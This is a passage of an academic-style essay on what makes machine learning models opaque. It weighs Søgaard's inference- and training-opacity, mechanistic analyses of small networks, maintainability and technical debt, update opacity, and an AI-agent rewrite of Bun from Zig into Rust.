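A cause can still define a kind of opacity, provided that we specify the effect first. Viral pneumonia, for example, is an inflammation of the lungs that a virus has caused. Someone with the virus but healthy lungs doesn't have it, and neither does someone whose pneumonia is bacterial. We can define opacity by mismatch in the same way:

*A model is opaque to an audience, with respect to a question about it, to the degree that some barrier makes it hard for them to understand the answer. It is opaque by mismatch to the degree that the barrier exists because optimisation arranged the model in a way that doesn't fit how that audience reasons.*

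Under this definition, the secret loan rule is opaque to applicants, but not because of a mismatch. The landline tree isn't opaque with respect to how it decides, but it may be with respect to why landlines predict repayment, if the records don't contain the reason. A mismatch makes the digit network opaque to people who want to know which features of a 7 it uses.

Even when the people in question are experts, we need to specify what they cannot explain about a network. They may be unable to say why, in general, it gives a particular output for an input, or how its parameters came from its training data. We can call these inference-opacity and training-opacity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls much the same difficulties prediction opacity and learning opacity. It distinguishes them before arguing that complexity may be a major cause of learning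 opacity. Saying only that optimisation and human reasoning are mismatched would not show which kind of opacity a network has.

Whether a model counts as opaque can also depend on the audience. Facchini and Termine report that scientists who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than models made of explicit rules, because the networks show how something built like a brain could produce vision. A lender's customer would almost certainly find explicit rules easier to understand.

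The repaired definition still contains the word "understand", so without an account of understanding it only replaces one term with a synonym. Susan's case supports one of the tests that Räz borrows, whether people can say how the output would change if something were different. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly bases transparency on causal explanations and treats it as a matter of degree. In one of its examples, a job applicant needs to know how the quality of their reference letters affects their chances, but not how the system encodes this. An applicant who can answer more questions about how such changes would affect the output understands the system better, and wrong answers are evidence against a claim that the system is transparent.

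We can test whether the mismatch causes opacity by first removing other barriers, such as secrecy and lack of training. Suppose a lender uses a secret deep network that its customers can't understand. The lender has to both publish the network and teach customers to read it, because they may lack the training to read a published network, and training alone wouldn't give them access to it. If they still can't understand the decisions, the barrier lies in the model or in how it fits their reasoning.

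Even that wouldn't prove that optimisation is the cause. A tax program written by hand, without any optimisation, can run to a million lines and be too long for any one person to understand. A large network might be hard to understand simply because of its size. We could separate the two explanations by comparing the network with a hand-written system of similar size. Programmers usually divide their work into parts that each have a purpose someone can state. If the network has no such parts, its size can't be the only reason it is hard to understand.

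## Which features of a neural network make it opaque?

Unlike a hand-written program of the same size, a trained network is produced by optimisation, works with continuous values, and has internal nodes with no assigned meaning. Any of these differences might explain why it is hard to understand. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, proposes a way to test them one at a time.

Søgaard coined the terms inference-opacity, which concerns how a network gets from inputs to outputs, and training-opacity, which concerns how it got its parameters. He compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

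### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard's test starts with a small, transparent model and adds a single property. If the model turns opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. Taking properties away from an opaque network could miss a sufficient property, because the network may be opaque for several reasons and stay opaque when one is removed, just as a book on a hard topic stays hard to read after its long sentences are shortened.

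He starts with a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes model, which combines probabilities. Suppose half of a lender's past borrowers repaid, and 10% of those who repaid had missed a payment before, compared with 50% of those who defaulted. A missed payment then lowers the odds of repayment from 1:1 to 1:5. Each further input multiplies the odds in the same way. A clerk could get every number in the model by counting records, so both its training and its decisions are transparent.

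The first property Søgaard adds is size. A naive Bayes model with a million parameters can be inference-opaque even though we can look at each parameter separately. Søgaard's example is a model that classifies film reviews. For a short review, we can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but as reviews get longer, the list of words that matter outgrows our short-term memory. Size is therefore sufficient for inference-opacity, but not for training-opacity, because a clerk could still get any one of the million parameters by counting.

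A continuous model works with values anywhere on a scale, not just yes and no. Naive Bayes models are continuous, and small ones are transparent. If Søgaard is right, engineers can't make a network transparent just by restricting its weights to two values.

In a nonlinear model, the output needn't change in proportion to the inputs. Small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to read. Networks get their nonlinearity from functions that behave differently on either side of a threshold, and Søgaard chains two of these:

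f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

An input of 10 is below both thresholds, so the chain returns it unchanged. An input of 20 exceeds only the second threshold, which gives 4 × 20 + 3 = 83. An input of 40 exceeds both, so f returns 124 and g returns 499. The chain returns x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for anything higher. A long chain would be much harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes the difficulty to its length, which is a form of size.

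He calls a model instrumental if its parameters have no defined meaning, like the weights around a neural network's hidden nodes. He compares a hidden node to a compound quantity such as mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that splits on mass is still transparent, so he concludes that instrumentality isn't sufficient for either kind of opacity. But mass is too easy an example because it has a name and a role in physics, while a hidden node may combine its inputs into something people have no word for.

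The last property, incrementality, means that training uses the examples a few at a time, in some order. The perceptron, an early linear model, shows why the order can matter. Suppose a perceptron scores loan applicants as a × income + b × missed + c and approves those who score above 0. The numbers a, b and c start at 0 and change only after a mistake. If the model wrongly rejects someone, training adds 1 to c and to the weight of each input that equals 1. If it wrongly approves someone, training subtracts 1 instead.

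If training goes through the four kinds of applicant repeatedly, in the order of the table in the first section, it ends with a = 1, b = −2 and c = 0. If we swap the two middle applicants, only b changes, to −1. Both models make the right decisions, but nobody could explain why b is −2 in one of them without knowing the order. Real training may use millions of examples in a random order that nobody records, so Søgaard counts even a network with two parameters as training-opaque.

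Incrementality doesn't affect inference-opacity. An engineer who picked weights at random could, with incredible luck, get the same network that training produces, and the two copies would be equally hard to understand. Incrementality doesn't always cause training-opacity either. ID5R, a method for building decision trees, takes examples one at a time but ends with the same tree whatever their order.

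| Property added | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

One objection is that properties might be harmless separately but cause opacity together. Søgaard replies that other methods share several of these properties with networks. Online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of examples, can be large, instrumental and incremental, but small ones are clearly inference-transparent. He also says he has found no small model that is inference-opaque and conjectures that there are none, but admits he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source of opacity.

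### A one-line rule that is hard to predict

The lending rule that used remainders after division by 16 was short but obscure. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* gives another example, the logistic map, which biologists use to model how one generation's population affects the next. With a growth rate of 4, the map replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Applying this rule ten times turns 0.51 into 0.530 and 0.52 into 0.996.

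Suppose a lender puts each applicant's credit score, from 0 to 1, through ten rounds of this rule and approves anyone who ends above 0.75. The lender rejects an applicant with 0.51, approves one with 0.52 and rejects one with 0.53. Although the rule has only one parameter, the number 4, it leads the lender to approve applicants in 512 separate ranges of scores.

Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what it takes to say why a model gives an output "in general". Anyone with a calculator can follow the ten rounds and see how 0.52 became 0.996, but a loan officer can't say anything simple about which scores do well. The rule is transparent if experts only need to be able to follow the calculation, but opaque despite its small size if they need to anticipate its behaviour without running it.

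Søgaard could reply that ten rounds make the rule larger than it looks. In a footnote, he accepts that parameters aren't all alike, and that a deep network is more complex than its parameter count suggests because its parts interact more. But this reply changes the conjecture, because size would no longer mean the number of parameters. If size came to include anything that makes a model hard to follow, the conjecture would be true by definition.

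### Taking a small network apart

Networks that learned a simple task are a fairer test than the logistic rule, which nobody trained. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. The network learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It was a transformer, the design behind modern language models, with one layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 226,000 weights.

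A programmer could do this task in one line, by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues found that the network instead turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is 9/12 of a turn and 5 is 5/12. Their sum is 14/12, a full turn plus 2/12, which points to 2.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using identities such as

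cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle for one hour. The right answer scores 1 and the others score lower. With only one value of w, however, two of the wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with five different values of w and adds up the scores, because only the right answer scores high on all five.

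The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. When they deleted the five frequencies that correspond to these angles, the network did no better than chance. Deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. A formula with only the five cosines also explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

This case raises a problem for Søgaard's claim that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. The network is far too big to hold in short-term memory, yet people now understand its main method well enough to describe it in a few sentences. Søgaard's film-review argument relies on the absence of such a summary, and he accepts that some problems have compact solutions. A more accurate claim would be that size makes a model opaque when nobody has a short description of what it does. The case doesn't refute Søgaard's conjecture, though,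 because a network with 226,000 weights isn't small.

Nanda and colleagues' analysis turned an opaque network into a largely understood one without changing its weights. Søgaard defines an opaque network as one that experts cannot explain "upon inspection", but doesn't specify how long they may inspect it or with what tools. The network is still opaque if experts get only a few minutes, but if they get as long as they like, we can't call a network opaque just because nobody has explained it yet.

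### An unexplained network with 432 weights

A better test of the conjecture is *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understood the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | fully |
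| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | only in part, despite substantial effort |

ARC's demanding standard for full understanding requires people to estimate the network's accuracy by deducing it from the weights, instead of measuring it on examples. The standard also limits how many unexplained coincidences the deduction can rely on. For the network with 10 parameters, the researchers deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

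The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden nodes, and the researchers worked out roughly what five of them do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and the researchers couldn't explain them in the same way. They did build a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy, using 22 hidden nodes. With 22 hidden nodes, this design has 726 weights, although some may be zero.

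The hand-built network is larger and more accurate than the trained one but easier to understand, at least for the people who built it, so size can't explain why the trained network is more opaque. The trained network seems harder to understand because optimisation spread the computation across nodes that don't each have a clear function, as the mismatch account would predict.

A linear model with 432 weights would be much easier to understand than this network, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. So although Søgaard might reasonably say that 432 parameters is already a lot for a person, how large a model can get before it becomes opaque depends on how its parts interact. The network also seems inference-opaque by Søgaard's own definition, despite its small size. He might say that ARC's standard is too strict, since his definition only requires experts to say why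 the network gives its outputs, but they can do that only for some of the nodes, not for the whole network.

### Do labels make a model interpretable?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with Søgaard about instrumentality. Søgaard thinks a model can be transparent even if its parts have no defined meaning. Wentworth argues in a blog post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), that interpretability is precisely about finding out what the parts mean.

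His example is a causal diagram, in which arrows show what causes what. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and room temperature, how those affect their sleep, and how their sleep affects their work the next day. If we replaced the labels with random strings, the model would work as before but look much less interpretable.

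Wentworth then compares a node labelled "tree" with an unlabelled neural network node that seems to respond to trees. The label doesn't prove that the first node tracks trees reliably, so we would have to check it just as we would check the second. He suggests we are lucky that deep networks are winning, because at least their lack of labels makes it obvious that we don't understand them.

Several people replied in the comments:

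- One pointed out that a probabilistic model may need far fewer parameters than a network for the same problem. With 5 unlabelled parameters against 5,000, the smaller model is clearly more interpretable. With a trillion against a quadrillion, neither is.
- Another argued that structure helps even without labels. If researchers discovered that a network was carrying out a known method of inference on a large causal diagram, they would have made huge progress. People who use causal diagrams directly know this from the start. Wentworth said he at least partly accepted this argument.
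- A third thought the comparison was between building and learning. An engineer can design a network by hand and choose a meaning for each node, and the result may be easy to interpret. Causal diagrams look clear because people usually draw them by hand.

Wentworth also agreed that a probabilistic model would be more interpretable than a neural network for the same system, but maintained that both share the main problem of connecting a model's parts to the world.

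The loan tree suggests that Wentworth's argument applies better to a network's internal nodes than to its inputs. The lender's records determine what goes in the "missed payment" column, so we could recover that label from the records if someone deleted it, but nothing similar fixes the meaning of a node in the middle of a network.

Even without labels, we can learn a lot from a small tree. If the loan tree used V1 and V2 for income and missed payments, a reader could still say that it approves only when V1 is 1 and V2 is 0, and that changing V2 would reverse an approval, but not what V2 stands for. The tree is transparent by Søgaard's definition, since an expert can say which inputs led to the output, but uninterpretable by Wentworth's. The two definitions concern different questions about the tree, which is why the repaired definition of opacity in the previous section specifies a question.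 Labels can't be the whole difference between a small tree and a large network, because without them we can still answer questions about the tree that we can't answer about the network.

### Why training is hard to understand

Søgaard traces training-opacity to the order of the training examples, but order had no effect on the network that learned clock addition, because every update used all the examples at once. Its training was still surprising. The network soon got all of its training sums right but did badly on new ones, and it took about 10,000 passes through the examples to reach nearly 100% on those too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. So incrementality may be sufficient for training-opacity, but training can be opaque without it.

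*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* addresses a broader problem than Søgaard does. It defines learning opacity as any lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training, including how fast training works and why grokking happens. It compares training to complex systems in nature, such as animal populations, and identifies three properties they share.

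Neural networks are opaque partly because they are sensitive to their starting point. Training begins with random weights drawn from a distribution that researchers choose. Changing a single setting of that distribution can determine whether a network learns at all. In one experiment, the choice of distribution changed the error on test examples by up to 12%.

Another feature that makes a network opaque is feedback during training. Each change to a weight depends on the current values of all the weights and affects every later change. The third is sensitivity to the training data, including both the order and the content of the examples. In one experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training image changed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

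We can apply Søgaard's test to these properties too. The loan score in the first section had feedback, since the weight for missed payments started to change only after the weight for income had changed. We could still follow each step and work out where the weights would settle, so feedback alone is not sufficient for training-opacity, though it may be in a network with millions of weights. The same is true of dependence on the starting weights. In the model with a duplicated column, different starting weights led to different final weights, but the reason was easy to see.

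Søgaard and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* also disagree about whether better records would help. Søgaard thinks a network's training history is inaccessible only if nobody has kept it, although summarising it would be a huge task. The complexity paper points out that researchers can have the algorithm, data, code and every setting, and still be unable to predict even roughly how training will go.

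Researchers also can't tell from the task alone what a network will learn. After Nanda and colleagues' analysis, other researchers found networks that did clock addition in different ways. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions.

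The complexity paper concludes that some opacity may be irreducible, because we couldn't remove these properties without changing how networks learn. But people can sometimes understand a process without making it simpler. Nanda and colleagues did this when they explained why their network surprisingly and suddenly improved on new sums. Once they knew the five frequencies, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. The network had first memorised its training sums, then slowly built the method with angles. The improvement came at the end, when a penalty on large weights removed what it had memorised.

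### Eight sources of opacity

Søgaard considers only the network and its training. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, also include the people and organisations around a system. They list eight sources in three groups, each with possible remedies:

| Group | Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Millions of interacting parameters | Simplify the model, or explain only the relevant part |
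| Architectural | Foreign representation | A network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people | Match its patterns to human concepts, or invent new ones |
| Analytical | Missing skills or knowledge | A user can't read code | Education, or explanations for that audience |
| Analytical | Missing tools | Nobody has a way to visualise the system's workings | Develop the tools |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | An analysis needs too much time or computing power | More resources, or a cheaper method |
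| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | A programmer relies on a colleague's work without being able to assess it | Collaboration, or trustworthy experts |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Nobody remembers how an old program works | Reverse engineering, or better documentation |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | A company keeps its formula secret | Disclosure laws, or open-source software |

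The sources overlap. Mann and colleagues note that complexity could also count as an analytical source, since it is a problem only because human abilities are limited. The clock network fits several rows because it had many interacting weights, represented numbers in an unfamiliar way, and could be understood only with special tools.

The list is more useful than a definition for fixing a system, because it helps identify the right remedy. But it doesn't define opacity, because these sources, like the mismatch, can be present without making a system opaque. For example, researchers now understand how the clock network adds, though it still has 226,000 weights.

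The list also can't serve as a definition, because the meaning of "opaque" would then change whenever someone found another source. Burrell listed three sources, and Mann and colleagues added others that earlier overviews had left out, including missing tools. A system that nobody could understand for lack of tools was opaque before anyone listed missing tools as a source. Mann and colleagues could recognise them as a source because they defined opacity separately, as a barrier to knowing about or understanding a system.

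## Is a system that is hard to maintain also uninterpretable?

Programmers who inherit old software often can't explain its outputs and are afraid to change it. These two problems occur together so often that they are easy to conflate.

The international standard for software quality, quoted in the software-architecture guide arc42, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. Modifications include corrections, improvements and adjustments to new circumstances. Whether people can safely change a lender's software is therefore a separate question from whether they can say why it gives its outputs.

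### Four lending systems

| | People can say why it gives its outputs | People can't say why it gives its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to change safely** | A three-line rule with documented inputs and a set of tests | A network that the lender's software retrains and tests every night |
| **Hard to change safely** | The same three-line rule, fed by undocumented data sources | A chain of networks, each trained to correct the one before |

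Suppose the three-line rule rejects anyone whose income is below $27,000, rejects anyone who has missed a payment in the last year, and approves everyone else. The income figures come from another company's software, which has always reported them 10% too low. The person who wrote the rule wanted a minimum income of $30,000 and chose $27,000 to compensate, but didn't write this down.

Suppose the supplier corrects its figures. An applicant who earns $28,000 would previously have been recorded as earning $25,200 and rejected. The rule now approves them, although nobody at the lender has changed anything. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), call this an unstable data dependency. They also warn about undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If the marketing department's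 software has been reading the list of rejected applicants, raising the minimum to $30,000 could disrupt a campaign that the loan team doesn't know about.

The rule is hard to maintain, but anyone can still read it and explain each of its decisions.

The nightly network has the opposite problem, since it is easy to maintain but hard to interpret. Each night, the lender's software trains a new version on the latest records and compares it with the old version on applicants that neither has seen. It also checks that the predicted share of repayments matches the actual share, and keeps the old version if the new one would approve an unusual number of people. Sculley and colleagues recommend checks like these, but note that a useless model that always predicted the average would pass the repayment check. Engineers could keep this network running for years without being able to say why it rejected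 a particular applicant.

Some changes to the network would still be difficult. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel describes how Google researchers generated pictures of what an image network had learned to recognize as dumbbells, and found that the pictures included arms. The training photographs had probably shown people lifting the dumbbells. It is hard to tell which nodes to alter to correct a fault like this, so researchers usually retrain the network, for instance on pictures of dumbbells without arms. They can fix the fault without locating it in the weights, but they first have to discover that the network relies on arms.

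The last system, the chain of networks, is both opaque and hard to maintain. One network might assess personal loans, a second might adjust the first's results for car loans, and a third might adjust the second's results for used cars. Improving the first network could make the decisions about used cars worse.

If "uninterpretable" meant "hard to maintain", the three-line rule would be uninterpretable, so the definition would fail the first of the seven criteria, which is to sort the clear cases correctly. A mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning can also have effects without making a model opaque, and difficult maintenance is the main example.

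### Hidden technical debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992. A shortcut in the code saves programmers time now but makes every later change harder, and that extra work is like interest on a debt. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in 2015 that machine learning systems are especially prone to technical debt, because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software plus others that come from the data and don't show up in the code. They estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest mostly moving data in and out. Someone could therefore understand the model completely and still know little about most of the software that needs maintaining.

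One of the paper's central ideas is entanglement, summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the lender removes missed payments from the trained loan score in the first section and retrains it, the weight for income falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although nobody's income has changed. The slogan is a slight exaggeration. If the score had also included a constant, the weight for income would have been 1/2 both before and after, and only the constant would have changed. But maintainers can't assume that the other weights will stay the same when a model has thousands of correlated inputs.

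Entanglement can also mean that improving one part of a system makes the whole system worse. Suppose three small decision trees vote on ten test applicants. The first tree is wrong about applicants 1, 2 and 3, the second about 4 and 5, and the third about 6 and 7. No two trees are wrong about the same applicant, so the majority is always right. An engineer then improves the first tree so that it is wrong only about applicants 4 and 6. Another tree is already wrong about each of those applicants, so the majority now makes two mistakes instead of none. Anyone can read the trees and explain every vote, but engineers can't safely improve one tree without checking the others.

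A model in use can also affect its own future training data. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a rule wrongly rejects everyone without a landline, the lender will never collect the records that would reveal the mistake. Sculley and colleagues say that such feedback creates "analysis debt", because it makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release.

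Some of the technical debt comes from ordinary code rather than from learning. Engineers often test an idea by adding an optional branch to working code, then leave it there. Twenty such options, each on or off, give over a million combinations, which is too many to test. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

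### Workarounds and lost knowledge

Kludges, which are local fixes that work but have no principled reason behind them, can make old code hard both to understand and to change. Creel discusses kludges in climate models, which scientists build by joining smaller models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. A kludge may keep the combined program running, but nobody can say that it represents clouds more accurately or carries out a known statistical method. With enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm its programmers think it follows. Kludges also make the program harder to extend.

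Mann and colleagues add that kludges often arise when people develop a program together in many rounds, so the knowledge behind them is easily lost. They count lost knowledge among eight sources of opacity, and their main example is COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still use. Most computing courses dropped COBOL decades ago, and the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring, so companies lack people who can maintain the code.

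A company may be unable to change its COBOL programs safely even after hiring someone who can read them. Suppose a bank's program gives customers of branch 17 an extra 30 days to pay. A trainee who learns COBOL can find the line responsible and explain why a customer got the extra time. But the trainee can't learn from the code whether the law required the extension or a manager once granted it as a favour to the branch, so deleting the line is risky if nobody remembers.

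### Which kind of transparency is missing?

Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. She argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

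For example, two software packages, CLASS and CAMB, implement the same model in cosmology. Scientists knew the algorithm, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. They lacked structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmic rays cause a different problem for telescopes on high-altitude balloons, because they can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Even someone who understood the algorithm and code perfectly would need to know what happened during that run to detect the corruption.

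We can use the same division to locate the failures described so far:

| System | What goes wrong | Transparency that people lack |
|---|---|---|
| Three-line loan rule | The supplier corrects its income figures without warning | Run |
| Cosmology software | Two programs for the same model disagree | Structural |
| Climate model | Kludges alter the algorithm | Functional |
| Nightly network | Nobody can say why it rejects an applicant | Functional |

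The COBOL case doesn't fit neatly, because Creel deliberately leaves out opacity that comes from a lack of skill.

Søgaard classifies both inference-opacity and training-opacity as functional, so his analysis doesn't cover the loan rule's problem. On Creel's account, the rule does lack one kind of transparency, because nobody at the lender can explain why an applicant's reported income rose overnight. The lender's staff can still explain why the rule approved someone with that income.

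### When maintenance makes a system harder to understand

Suppose the nightly network approves an applicant on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday. Joshua Hatherley calls this update opacity if experts can't, on inspection, say why in general the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that people learn from experience when to trust a system, and that an update can make that experience outdated without their noticing.

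They describe several ways update opacity can arise. The lender may not have recorded what changed, the loan officers may not have access to the records, or the records may be too technical for them to use. The first can happen even with a readable model. If the lender replaces one small decision tree with another and doesn't keep the old one, nobody can explain why today's decision differs from last month's, even though anyone can use the new tree to explain today's decision.

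A lender can't solve this by refusing to update the model, because it would get worse as circumstances changed. Loan officers need to hear about some updates so that they don't rely on outdated expectations, but hearing about every one would overload them. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose disclosing changes that are large enough to affect how people should use the system.

They don't think existing rules are enough. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", broadly an unforeseen change that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. Many updates fall below this threshold but still affect how people should interpret the outputs. Engineers have tools for tracking such updates, but the tools don't determine which ones matter to a loan officer.

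Frequent updates can keep a system working well while making it harder to understand over time. Good version records, which are also part of maintenance, make the system easier to understand.

### Is failing to predict a change a failure to understand?

A critic could argue that maintenance and interpretability aren't separate. One test of understanding that Räz borrows is whether people can say what would happen if something were different. Programmers who can't predict what a change will break fail this test, so they don't understand the system.

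The software standards partly support the critic. *Maintainability*, a guide to them, lists "analysability" as one part of maintainability. Analysability includes how well people can assess the effects of an intended change and find the cause of a failure. Sculley and colleagues also suggest judging technical debt partly by how quickly new team members can get up to speed.

The critic is right that tangled code can make a program harder to understand. Beisbart asks how the predicted sea-level rise would change if clouds were treated differently, which is a question about changing the program rather than its input. If the code that produced the prediction is too tangled to change safely, scientists may be unable to answer, and then they don't fully understand why the program gave that prediction.

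The argument is weaker for the three-line rule. The lender's staff can say exactly how a different applicant, or a different minimum income, would change the rule's decisions. They don't understand the supplier's software or the other departments that use the results. If that made the rule uninterpretable, the rule would become less interpretable when the marketing department started reading its output, even though the rule hadn't changed.

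The two properties occur together when people have to edit a computation by hand and the obstacle is inside that computation. To change a part safely, they need to know what it contributes to the output, and they need the same knowledge to explain the output. A system can have one property without the other when the obstacle is elsewhere, as with the loan rule, or when people can replace the computation without reading it, as with the nightly network.

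### Governing a system that nobody can explain

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so they must have reasons for that decision. We can examine the design by asking what requirements the system had to meet, who chose them and which alternatives they rejected. Tests help because they record what the software is supposed to do.

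We can also examine a system's inputs, outputs and effects. For example, the news organisation ProPublica studied a score that US courts use in bail decisions and found that black arrestees were nearly twice as likely as white arrestees to be wrongly rated at high risk of another arrest. Kroll thinks regulators should require evidence of this kind, along with a record of the designers' assumptions and choices, instead of an explanation for each output. He calls it malpractice for a company to use a system without adequate grounds for thinking it suitable.

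This is a good argument that people can govern the nightly network, but it doesn't show that the network is transparent. A lender can have excellent reasons for using a network and still be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected them. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand and that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover them. He replies that using such a system is a choice. That makes the lender responsible for what the system does, but it doesn't help anyone explain a particular decision.

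Validation sometimes depends on interpretability too. Kroll imagines a credit model that scores borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which may correlate with income but doesn't make anyone creditworthy. He says the lender should reject this model during testing. But if the model learned the pattern from photographs, the lender would first have to find out that its scores depended on clothes.

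### Rewriting code with AI agents

Tests can also let people change a system on a scale that used to be impractical. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. He supervised up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time, and they finished in 11 days at a cost of around $165,000.

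Rewrites by hand also tend to overrun because other engineers keep adding features to the old program in the meantime. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can become more than two years. The AI agents that rewrote Bun were fast in part because they could check the new code against many existing tests that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in.

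Sumner wanted the move to Rust to make Bun easier to maintain. In Zig, programmers had to remember to release memory everywhere the program used it, and forgetting caused leaks and crashes. Rust can release memory automatically and rejects many mistakes before the program runs. The agents otherwise kept close to the original code, and Sumner says anyone who understands the old code understands the new. If he is right, the rewrite made Bun easier to maintain without making it much easier or harder to understand. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

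In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to catch the bugs in a million new lines. The tests are better evidence that the two versions behave alike than that either is free of bugs, and even that evidence is incomplete. Sumner reports 19 new faults, all since fixed, although the new code passed every test before he merged it. One came from a check that looked much the same in both languages. Rust leaves this kind of check out of the released program, and this one contained a step that the program needed. A programmer could know the algorithm, read that line and still be wrong about what the code did, which is a failure of structural transparency.

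The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concludes more broadly from Bun that programming languages used to lock projects in and increasingly don't (quoted in Willison, 2026). Companies are also trying agents on code that their staff dread. *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) describes a project to rewrite 66,000 lines with more than twelve years of technical debt. The project had a schedule of six weeks and an AI budget of $10,000.

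These projects suggest that maintainability depends on the maintainers' tools as well as on the code. A program that would have taken a team a year to translate became much easier to change when better agents arrived, even though its code was the same. Interpretability also depends on tools, as the analysis of the clock-addition network showed, but a tool that improves one may not improve the other. An agent could translate the bank's COBOL program into a modern language and faithfully copy the line about branch 17 without anyone learning why the line was there.

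## Does interpretability belong to the model or to its explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether a neural network is interpretable if people can understand an explanation of it but not the network itself. The same question arises when a customer can't read a bank's COBOL program but understands a programmer's account of it. We could call the program interpretable because the customer understands the account, or we could say that the account is easy to understand but the program is still as hard to read as before.

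### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues hold that neural networks already have explanations. They apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network that rates breast density in mammograms.

| Account | What an explanation does | For the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces an event from laws and particular facts | The weights and pixel values together entail the rating |
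| Inductive-statistical | Shows that an event was likely | The training method and data make accurate ratings likely |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the processes and interactions that led to an event | Signals travel between nodes and combine |
| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce an event | Nodes and layers turn an image into a rating |

They argue that an explanation of these kinds remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Extra premises may make a valid deduction too long to follow, but it is still valid. Complexity can, however, prevent understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation.

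Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and interpretability as the ability to do this.

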